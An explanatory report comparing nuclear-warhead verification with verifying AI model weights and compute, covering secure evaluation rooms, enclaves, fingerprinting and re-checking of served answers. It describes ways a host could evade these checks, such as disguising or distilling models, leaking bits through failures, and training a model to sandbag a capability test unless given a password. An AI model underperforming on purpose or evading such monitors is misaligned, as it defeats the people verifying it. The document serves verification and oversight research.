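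More generally, if the host has altered m of N machines and the inspector opens k of those not in use, the cheat succeeds with probability

P = (m/N) × C(N − m, k) / C(N − 1, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten machines, an inspector who opens only one gives the host a 28 per cent chance, if the host alters five. Opening three cuts the host's best chance to 13 per cent.

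The UK–Norway teams tried this with seals in 2010 and lost sight of the second set for a while. With measuring equipment, too, both sides would have to watch the chosen machine from its selection until the measurement ended. The formula also assumes that the inspector's laboratory will recognise an altered machine when it opens one. Random choice makes a good examination more useful but can't replace it. If the laboratory misses a well-hidden change nine times in ten, the host can alter all ten machines and still have a 39 per cent chance of escaping detection after the laboratory has opened nine, even if each examination is an independent chance to spot the change.

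Tests on unclassified sources check the machine's behaviour instead of its parts. The inspector measures a known sample and sees whether the right lights come on. But the samples have to be unclassified, which makes cheating possible. Even if the machine's mode is hidden from its analyser, as in the AVNG, an altered analyser could identify the test samples by their radiation, give correct results for those and show green for everything else.

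To make such a trick harder, Langner and colleagues suggested an electronic pulse simulator, which imitates the signals that a detector sends to the rest of the system. An inspector could use it to feed in patterns that the host had never seen, without relying on the host's plutonium. Because the simulator bypasses the detector, the detector needs a separate test. Testing also can't rule out a hidden response to an input that nobody tried.

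### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade machines, because its designers had no reason to build in a flaw that would defeat warhead inspections decades later. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and is so slow and simple that it leaves very little room for a hidden program.

Engineers also understand the 6502 unusually well. One project photographed the chip in enough detail to reconstruct its whole circuit, and another used the result to build a working copy, transistor by transistor.

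To show that such a chip could do the job, Kütt and Glaser connected a sodium iodide detector to an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. They added two circuit cards of their own design, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The program, about 4,000 bytes long, collects 262,144 counts, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the result with a template, much as TRIS does. At 2,000 counts per second, a typical rate for an inspection, the measurement takes just over two minutes.

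The reference item was a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the program clearly distinguished them. The result shows a 1 MHz processor is fast enough, but it is limited evidence about real warheads, because the team measured neither plutonium nor two slightly different examples of a genuine item.

The argument from age also has gaps. It covers the processor but not the newer parts on the two cards, such as a ready-made high-voltage module, which the team thinks simpler parts could replace. Factories still make the 6502, so a chip with that name on it could be new, and a forger could put a modern circuit in a vintage case. For future work, Kütt and Glaser suggested X-raying the chips and comparing them with the known layout, or finding a way to prove their age.

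### Why computing makes the problem harder

An old processor would be far too slow to check model weights. Even if a 1 MHz chip could read one byte per clock cycle, it would need more than 11 days to read a terabyte, and much longer to compute the hash. Running a large model takes AI chips with billions of transistors.

Neither side can fully inspect such a chip. Researchers have sabotaged circuits by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses this example to argue that researchers should largely give up trying to build a general-purpose processor that two rival states could both trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan,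 Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of protecting chips from design through fabrication, finds that no single technique is enough, and recommends combining several.

The computer industry's usual answer is the trusted execution environment. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as a dedicated module within a larger chip that isolates a program from everything else running on the chip. The chip typically also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a statement of which program is running. A remote customer can check the signature before sending private data. The computer's owner shouldn't be able to read that data or change the program.

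This may be good enough for a company renting computers, but it is weaker against a state for two reasons. The first is that both sides have to trust the manufacturer, which is subject to some government's laws and pressure. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. TRIS avoided this dependence by generating its signing key from two random numbers, one from each side.

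The other reason is that the host keeps the chip in its own building. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the keys stored on a chip. A host who did so could sign false statements that looked genuine. They suggest identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. That would help an inspector confirm which chip is being inspected, but not whether its reports are true.

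Some researchers still want to put the safeguards on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a guarantee processor that would sit on the same device as an AI chip and make verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. Cankaya objects that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, and that nobody can yet prove a chip hasn't been sabotaged. Measuring from outside the chip also requires trusted equipment. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, examines what an inspector could infer from a data centre's electricity use, but has to assume that the inspector trusts the meter.

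### One room, three sets of computers

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes to do without a shared processor. In this design, a secure evaluation environment is a small, isolated computing room inside the host's data centre, possibly no bigger than three server racks. It contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software. A check would work like this:

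1. The inspector names the data to check by its hash, which monitoring equipment recorded earlier. The request enters through a one-way link.
2. The host supplies the data, along with any details needed to repeat the computation that produced it.
3. Optical splitters send identical copies to all three sets of computers.
4. Each set confirms that the data matches the hash, repeats the computation and applies the agreed test.
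5. The computers compare verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room.
6. If they agree, a short answer goes to both sides. When there is no violation, it might contain only the hashes that the inspector asked about.

The inspector's computers have access to the host's secrets, but they can't send anything out unless the host's computers have independently produced the same message. The host's computers can't turn a failure into a pass, because the inspector's computers would produce a different message. Either side can still block an answer by failing to produce a matching message.

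An identical message can still carry hidden information in its exact timing or in subtle changes to the light. The host therefore receives the outgoing signal, converts it to electricity, and sends it out again as new light on its own schedule. The host could tamper with the answer during this step, so another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's equipment for comparison.

The computers still have to be powerful enough to run an AI model, and powerful computers are hard to secure. Cankaya would have each side use a small, simple computer, which it trusts, to direct a fast one, which it doesn't. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs but not the host's claimed result, so a corrupted fast computer can't copy the expected answer. The small computer then compares the fast one's result with the host's.

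### What both sides still have to trust

In this design, the parts that both sides must inspect are physical and fairly simple. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one leaks into the other. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a splitter has no transistors or software to subvert. Other components let light through in only one direction. Either side could remove any of these parts without warning and take it to a laboratory, which would be impossible with a machine that had stored secrets.

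Sometimes the two sides also need random numbers that neither controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a coin-flip protocol for generating them, as part of a related design for a gateway that monitors a data centre's traffic. Some fields in internet traffic have to be unpredictable for security, and whoever chose their values could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore picks a number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the devices reveal the numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The devices then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101.

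If one side picks its number at random, the other can't control the result. But the other side can foresee a result it doesn't want and refuse to reveal its own number, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a failure. The same method could decide which of ten identical machines to open.

Failures can leak information in the evaluation environment too. The inspector's computer could send the inspector one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking the result. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on such failures. If the limit were one a week, the computer could leak about 52 bits a year. That is negligible next to a terabyte of weights, but in five years it would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

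Nor can anyone tell from a disagreement who caused it. Cankaya relies on a theory of covert adversaries, meaning parties who will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L the loss from being caught and G the gain from cheating. If being caught costs ten times what cheating would gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough. But if the cheat can plausibly blame a faulty cable, L shrinks, and so does the deterrent. Inspectors who treat every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree on steps for investigating a mismatch, but leaves those steps undefined.

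The design also depends heavily on physical security. After a check, the inspector's computers have held the host's secrets, so the host can't let them leave intact. They have to stay in the host's building, where the host's staff might tamper with them. This brings back the problem of who handled the machine last. Cankaya proposes cameras, sensors, spot checks and perhaps guards from different backgrounds. A few racks are easier to guard than a whole data centre, but both rivals have to trust the security of the room to avoid having to trust the same chip.

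### How the parts correspond

Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the evaluation environment. Most of its parts do have a nuclear counterpart:

| Task | Nuclear information barrier | Secure evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the secret data | A detector reads radiation from the item | No counterpart: the host supplies a file |
| Process it | One system that both sides must trust | Separate computers for each side and a third party |
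| Limit what comes out | Threshold unit and yes-or-no lights | Comparison of verdicts, then a short agreed answer |
| Keep signals one-way | Data barrier | One-way optical links |
| Block stray signals | Shielded cabinet or room | Isolated, guarded room |
| Clear the secrets | Volatile memory, and a watchdog that cuts the power | Memory wiping |
| Share a signal | Signal splitters, proposed in 2001 | Optical splitters |
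| Test on non-secret items | Unclassified plutonium | Not specified, but public models could serve |

Langner and colleagues intended the nuclear splitters only to let a plant and the IAEA share an expensive detector. They did not propose rival computers that would check each other.

The most serious gap is the lack of an equivalent to the radiation detector. A trustworthy detector takes measurements from the warhead itself, but the environment can check only the file that the host supplies. The hash links that file to an earlier record, which is only as reliable as the equipment that made it. All three sets of computers could therefore work perfectly and produce the same accurate result for the wrong file.

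Testing the equipment may be easier in computing than in the nuclear case. Unclassified plutonium samples can be very different from weapon parts, but many developers publish their models' weights, which are the same kind of file as the secret ones. An inspector could run several public models through the environment, including some chosen at the last minute, and compare the verdicts with results obtained at home. A subverted computer would be less able to distinguish such a test from a real inspection.

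The evaluation environment is also programmable, whereas the AVNG's tests were fixed. Inspectors could apply new tests to old records, which makes it harder for a host to prepare a deception. But an inspector who could run any test could also extract a secret one bit at a time, as would have been possible by changing the AVNG's mass threshold. As one safeguard, the trusted computers in Cankaya's design check that both sides have signed a program before running it, so the two sides would have to agree on every new test.

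### What exists

Nobody has built the evaluation environment. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes. The draft leaves basic questions open, including how to install each side's computers, how to power them without creating a hidden channel, and which device should feed in the data.

The gateway is slightly further along. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, where it ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They note that other teams have built the main components separately, and think a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another architecture in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

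Some related ideas have reached the prototype stage. In TrustGuard, a small, simple circuit checks a complex processor's work before letting any output through. Its developers tested the design in simulation and built a version of the checking circuit from about 3,500 lines of hardware code. An earlier project, SAFER PATH, proposed spreading a computation over different kinds of untrusted processor, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip. The prototype therefore didn't test the feature that matters most for Cankaya's design, that a flaw in one side's computers should not also be present in the other's.

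The guarded room may become unnecessary if the mathematics improves enough. In Cankaya's alternative plan, the host produces a purely mathematical zero-knowledge proof that it ran a computation correctly. The inspector could check the proof on its own computer, and none of the inspector's equipment would handle the secret data. Researchers have produced such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters, but proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) took one AI chip about 13 minutes. Standard versions also require the host to reveal the model's architecture, and they don't exactly reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a later replacement for the room, suited at first to checking small random samples.

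## Could an inspector recognise a model without seeing its weights?

Even an evaluation room that both sides trust needs a test to run. The host supplies a terabyte of numbers and claims they are a particular model, and the test must return a yes or no on whether that claim is true. The attribute tests and templates developed for warheads both work on weights, though not equally well.

### Attributes of a model

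An inspector could ask the room to check any of these properties and report only pass or fail. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Agreed test | What else would pass |
|---|---|---|
| File size | About two terabytes | Two terabytes of random numbers |
| Parameter count | One trillion parameters | An untrained model of the same size |
| Architecture | The parameters fit an agreed arrangement of layers | The same untrained model |
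| Score on agreed tasks | At least 70 per cent of questions right | Any other model that is good enough |

A host can fake the first three with almost no effort. A high score is harder to fake because it requires a trained model, so this test resembles the AVNG's test of plutonium mass. It shows that the file contains a valuable model, but not which one. A host who had promised to delete its best model could offer an older one or one that someone else had published, just as a can of reactor plutonium turned all three of the AVNG's lights green.

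The score also helps only when the host wants the model to score well. If an agreement capped the model's capability, the host would want a low score and could train the model to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

Chance also affects the result. A model that gets 72 per cent of all possible questions right will score below 70 per cent on about 8 per cent of random 1,000-question tests. Chance also affected the UK–Norway barrier's results for items near its threshold, but an inspector testing a model can reduce the error by asking more questions.

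The questions have to stay secret from the host. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a host who knows them can train a model to answer them, and that some questions are dangerous in themselves, such as those testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The room therefore has to protect both sides' secrets, which the nuclear information barriers did not have to do.

### Two trials of a sealed test

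In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried out such an arrangement with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. The test ran in an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

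1. Anthropic and the Institute each set up a server with its own asset, a model or a set of test data, and a mock version with invented contents in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it.
3. Staff on both sides read the code and approved it. They could also check a signed statement of the software that the enclave was running.
4. The servers sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted links.
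5. The enclave ran the model on the data, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the test, and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

None of the assets was secret. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the Institute's data. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but it provided no evidence that the enclave would keep a secret from someone determined to get it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,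 frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the central milestone of protecting confidential assets on both sides.

Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today". That was optimistic, given that the test used five rows of data, although he limits the claim to material of low or medium sensitivity and doubts that today's enclaves could keep out a great power.

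A trial with real secrets followed within months. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google DeepMind announced the trial in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

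| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (proprietary) |
| Test data | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Could the evaluator see the weights? | They were already public | No |
| Could the model's owner see the test data? | It was already public | No |
| Who received the results? | The researcher who started the test | The evaluators |

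The second trial is much better evidence, but it would not satisfy a rival state. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Gemini relies on proprietary functions that the team found too hard to replace. Outsiders cannot build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement of what was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. An evaluator who mainly worries about test questions leaking by accident may accept this, as AVERI did, but an inspector who expects the host to cheat would be relying on the host's equipment.

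AVERI's staff also read and judged the model's answers themselves in the trial, rather than receiving only a pass or fail. That reveals little new about a model that customers can already question, but an unreleased model's answers would have to be marked automatically inside the room.

The trial also did not establish which model was in the enclave. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" among the main difficulties of such tests. Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights Google loaded were the ones it uses to serve its customers.

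### A template that leaks almost nothing

An inspector needs a template to identify a particular model, and the hash of the weight file is a very good one. By handing over the hash, the host commits to that exact file, which can then be checked against the hash in the room at any later inspection.

A radiation template has to allow for random counts and for differences between genuine warheads, so a close enough fake might pass. A true copy of a file is identical to the original, so the inspector can demand a perfect match. The chance that an unrelated file has the same SHA-256 hash is one in 2²⁵⁶, which is effectively zero. The host could also publish the hash, whereas a radiation template has to stay secret. Nobody could feasibly guess the file from its hash, because the file contains billions or trillions of numbers.

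The hash still leaks a little information, because anyone who already has a file can hash it and check whether it matches the host's. This would expose a host who was secretly using a published model. The host can prevent the leak by adding secret random padding to the file before hashing it, as the Princeton team did with its punched card.

The template's weakness is that it recognises only exact copies. A tiny model with four weights shows the problem:

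| | Weights | Output for the inputs 1, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8131, −0.2479, 0.0562, 0.3908 | 0.7643 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.81, −0.25, 0.06, 0.39 | 0.76 |

Rounding a model's weights leaves its outputs nearly the same but changes the file, so the new hash is unrelated to the old one. Developers often round weights to make a model cheaper to run, usually with little loss of ability. A few minutes of further training would also change the hash and leave the model about as capable as before.

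A host can change a model's hash without changing its answers. Each layer of a network contains many hidden units, which are small intermediate calculations, and the host can shuffle them if it shuffles their connections to match. The shuffled model has a new hash but computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding errors. Ten units alone have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a real layer has thousands of units.

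A matching hash therefore proves that two files are the same, while a mismatch proves almost nothing about whether they contain different models.

### Fakes and disguises

How much this weakness matters depends on what the host is trying to prove. A host dismantling a warhead gets credit for disarming if its item matches the template, so it would cheat by presenting a fake. A host hiding a model would instead disguise it to avoid a match.

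| Host's claim | Result the host wants | How it would cheat | Error that helps the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a warhead of the declared type | Match | Present a fake | The test accepts a different item |
| This file is the model we declared | Match | Present another model | The test accepts a different file |
| None of these files is the banned model | No match | Disguise a copy | The test overlooks an altered copy |

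A hash identifies a declared model better than any method warhead inspectors have for identifying a warhead. The host has no reason to alter the file, since changing even one bit would make it fail the hash check. If the host needs to update the model, it can declare a new hash.

The same test is nearly useless for a banned or supposedly deleted model. Designers of nuclear verification spent decades making fakes harder to pass off and had no reason to look for real warheads disguised as something else, so their work offers little help here. A model is also far easier to disguise, since a program can shuffle its hidden units in minutes without reducing its value to the host, while a convincing dummy warhead takes material and skill.

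### Recognising an altered copy

Computer scientists have studied disguised models because developers who suspect a rival of copying their model want to prove it. The rival wants to avoid a match, so the incentives are the same as in a search for a hidden model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare the weights of two models directly. Training begins from random numbers, and these largely determine which hidden unit ends up doing which job. Further training seldom moves a job to another unit, so unit 17 in a model usually still resembles unit 17 in its descendants. The test works like this:

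1. It pairs the units in one model with those in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
2. It checks how closely the pairing follows the original order.
3. It calculates a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance.

If two models are unrelated, every order is equally likely. With ten units, the chance that all of them are in their original places is one in 3.6 million. With thousands of units, even loose agreement is very unlikely to occur by chance.

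The team compared 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, a published model from Meta, which gave 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original.

Shuffling the hidden units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built another that withstands shuffling by lining up the units before comparing the models. It also works between models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of a large Llama model Meta had used to start a smaller one. It still found the related models when the team retrained whole layers from scratch.

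The improved test doesn't give exact p-values. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved as p-values should, but 141 pairs are too few to measure how often it would raise a false alarm at very strict settings. Even if only one unrelated file in 1,000 triggers an alarm, an inspector who scans 10,000 files will have to investigate about ten unrelated files that the host would rather keep private.

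Later methods summarise the weights in ways that shuffling doesn't change. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a table of weights stretches its inputs. It recognised descendants of Llama 2 after large-scale further training, where an older method called HuRef missed some. It also recognised models after pruning, which removes part of the network, and a model made by merging several others. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach without running the model, and compares it with other methods on 29 pairs. The paper leaves for future study the conditions that an inspector would face: larger models, merging, deliberate evasion by further training, and false matches in large collections.

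All these comparisons need both sets of weights, so they would have to be run on a reference copy and the suspect file inside the sealed room. The only output would be whether the two were related.

A developer can also plant a mark in its own model by training or editing it to give a particular answer to an unusual prompt. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the planted prompts drew the right answer 99.5 per cent of the time from a nine-billion-parameter model and 93 per cent of the time from a three-billion-parameter one. Finding the mark after the model has been merged with another or heavily pruned remains an open problem. In arms control, a host could defeat the method more simply by making a secret copy before planting the mark.

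Much of the reported success comes from tests in which nobody tried hard to remove the evidence. *EverTracer* (2025), another method for tracing stolen models, notes that researchers have yet to study deliberate erasure systematically. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent recognition schemes and completely bypassed all ten while keeping the models highly useful. That result doesn't show that the weight comparisons would fail too, but it is a good reason to doubt any success rate measured without an attacker.

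Distillation is even harder to detect. A host can train a new model on the old one's answers, then delete the old one. The new model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent, and their test should find no link. Distillation takes much more computation than shuffling, and the new model may be less capable. But the host would still have much of what the agreement was meant to remove, and comparing weights would not reveal this.

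For now, an alarm from one of these tests is strong evidence that two models are related, if the inspector can rule out a chance match. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated.

### Is the committed file the model in use?

Even when the host wants a match, the hash has an initialisation problem. A host could commit to a modest model and present that file at every inspection, and every hash would match even though the host ran a better model for its customers.

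Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments to show that the same code and weights run during an evaluation as during deployment or training. They acknowledge that the chips this relies on may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

The nuclear answer was to draw the golden copy at random from a deployed missile, because the host needs its deployed warheads to work. A developer similarly needs its customers to get good answers. An inspector can therefore sample answers that the model has already given and check whether the committed file produces them:

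1. The host commits to the hash of its weights and declares the software and settings it uses.
2. Recording equipment on the network stores a hash of each prompt and answer.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of these records at random.
4. The sealed room checks the hashes, runs the committed weights on each prompt, and reports whether the results agree with the recorded answers.

The comparison is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is artificial. The model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a measure of how far a recorded token departs from the expected one:

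δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The subscript v marks the token that the checker would have chosen, and c the token in the record. With a temperature of 1 and only three possible tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Model's score | Noise | Total | δ if this token is in the record |
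|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0 |
| red | 2.00 | 0.38 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| green | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.90 |

The checker expects "blue". If the record shows "red", a tiny numerical error could explain it. "Green" would suggest that the answer came from a different model, seed or settings.

The host must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, because for a one-word answer it could try seeds until the committed model happened to give the same word. The two sides could fix the seeds in advance or generate them jointly with a coin-flip protocol.

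The inspector should also sample ordinary traffic rather than rely on special test prompts. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero, where the lack of noise makes checking easiest, and use a worse model for all other requests.

### How many answers to check

If a share c of all answers came from some other model, and every check of such an answer exposed it, then the chance that n random checks would all pass is

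(1 − c)ⁿ

With c = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So if 300 random checks all pass, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the cheating share is below about 1 per cent. In general, this limit is about 3/n, which gives 0.03 per cent for 10,000 checks.

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a huge data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so repeating 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a dollar, not counting the sealed room. Checking is often faster than generating because the computer can process all the tokens in a finished answer at once instead of one by one.

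If a data centre produces ten million answers a day, one per cent is still 100,000 answers. Sampling is good at catching a host who routinely runs the wrong model, but poor at catching one who does so only a few times for something important.

The limit is also weaker if the check can miss a wrong answer. If it catches a wrong answer only half the time, 300 passes put the upper limit on the cheating share at 2 per cent instead of 1, and the inspector needs 600 passes to get back to 1 per cent.

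### When chips disagree

Honest answers can fail the check too, because computers round their results as they add. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling.

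These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model ranks highest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random noise, and gave 80 different answers. Once one token changes, everything after it may change too. Their checker therefore tests each token of the recorded answer given the tokens before it, instead of generating its own answer and comparing the two.

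When the provider and the checker shared a seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method also detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. With 300 tokens, it separated the rounded model from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, while keeping false alarms below 1 per cent. Rounding the model's working memory to 8 bits was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

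The figure of 300 checks applies when each answer is long enough, and the other model different enough, for a single check to show which model produced it. A slightly altered set-up often produces more than 95 per cent of the same tokens as the original, so a short answer may contain no evidence of the change. The checker then has to combine many answers and test the batch as a whole. If only 1 per cent of the answers in a batch came from the wrong model, the rest would dilute the signal.

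False alarms are also a problem. If an honest answer fails 1 per cent of the time, an honest host has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks without a failure. The failure rate would have to be below about one in 5,800 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The parties could instead allow a few failures, but a cheating host could then pass despite failing some checks, so the inspector would need more checks to reach the same limit.

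Different hardware makes the problem worse for some models. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, two smaller models gave almost equally clear results whether or not the provider and the checker used the same equipment. A larger model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, was less predictable. When the team accepted several types of chip, legitimate variation hid the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With identical chips and software, the team could detect even these small changes from a few thousand tokens.

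One widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from rounding the working memory, and the team left that package out of the main results. An inspector and a host would have to agree beforehand whether to count such differences as harmless.

The most reliable solution is to use the same chips and software on both sides, but this conflicts with Cankaya's design for the sealed room, which relies for security on computers from different suppliers running different programs. The room could compare the computers' verdicts rather than their raw numbers, but each computer would need its own allowance for honest variation, which would leave more room to cheat.

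Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove the variation on a given type of chip. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running models now offer this, but it slows them down because the chips can no longer divide the work in the fastest way. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them with a fixed order of calculation before releasing them, and redoing any that don't match. A checker with the same chip, software and weights can then require identical answers, and the false alarms from rounding should disappear.

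If all the checks passed, they would show that the committed file, or something very close to it, produced the recorded answers, but they would not cover answers that the equipment did not record. A developer could serve every customer from the committed model and keep a stronger one for its own staff, just as a state may have warheads in storage that it never puts on a missile.

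## Can weights be kept under seal?

A check on recorded answers can show which weights a developer runs for its customers, but not whether someone has taken a copy out of the building. An inspector would need a chain of custody to establish that, which nuclear inspectors would also use to track a warhead component between measurements.

After a component has passed its measurement, inspectors tag and seal its container and point cameras at the storage area. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an intact seal gives inspectors some confidence that the contents haven't changed since the container was sealed. If a simple seal is broken, they can't tell from it when or why it broke. The federation describes a more thorough alternative that combines active electronic seals with fixed monitoring devices in the building. Cameras and instruments need protection too, and *Tamper-Indicating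 Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews ways of showing whether anyone has interfered with them.

The Trilateral Initiative planned something similar for its plutonium stores. Shea (2001) wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that its monitoring systems were to verify each item's identity, integrity and location "at all times". One proposed tool was a storage probe, a simple detector that would stay beside a container and measure its total radiation without sorting the rays by energy. Suppose a container normally produces 10,000 counts an hour. Chance variation is about 100 counts, so a drop to 9,500 would strongly suggest that someone had removed or replaced the contents. Langner and colleagues valued the probes because inspectors could take containers off the shelf for remeasurement less often, and every movement is a chance to divert material. In 2001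 American laboratories were still developing the probes, and the evidence for them came from computer simulations.

Such a crude instrument can be useful because a component can be in only one place. If the plutonium is in storage, it isn't in a new warhead. A file, however, can be in storage and somewhere else at the same time.

### What a seal on a drive shows

Suppose inspectors lock a hard drive holding a model's weights in a sealed case. If the drive is still plugged in, the host computer can copy the weights through the cable without breaking the seal, so an intact seal shows only that the original drive is still in the case. If the inspectors unplug the drive and the case covers its socket, an intact seal also shows that nobody has read the drive since. But then nobody can run the model from that drive, and the seal doesn't show whether copies exist on other drives.

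Weights can't stay in a sealed container while the model is serving customers, because the host loads them into the memory of many chips and keeps spare copies in case machines fail. Inspectors would instead have to draw a boundary around all these copies and verify that no copy has left it since a stated moment. This would not account for copies that left earlier.

Nuclear inspectors have also used boundaries. The Department of Energy study that began in 1996 included continuous monitoring of a closed-off part of the dismantlement plant, with a check on every item going in or out. An American and British working group has since based a whole custody system for dismantlement on boundaries (Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023).

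A data centre's boundary is harder to monitor than a warhead store's for two reasons. First, a detector at the door can pick up radiation from plutonium, but a memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte and emits nothing that reveals its contents. Second, a warhead store can keep its doors shut for months, while a data centre has to send data out every second.

### Watching the cables

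*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes to monitor this traffic with network taps, which are devices that copy the data on a cable. Inspectors could attach them to individual chips, to servers or to larger groups of machines. Cankaya and colleagues put them at the edge of the data centre, on every link to the outside world. Their gateway device, which appeared earlier as an example of equipment that neither side has to take on trust, would work like this:

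1. All traffic in or out passes through the gateway. It sits at a point where the host has already decrypted incoming messages and has not yet encrypted outgoing ones.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that the host could use to hide a signal, and sends messages on at fixed times.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the host a copy, so the host can confirm that nothing else is going out.
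4. The host stores the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and challenges the host to produce the data behind them. The host sends the data and the original prompts to the secure evaluation environment, where computers check the hashes and rerun the model.

If the host had sent out pieces of the weights disguised as answers to customers, the rerun would not reproduce them. The host couldn't present innocent answers instead, because their hashes would not match the inspector's record.

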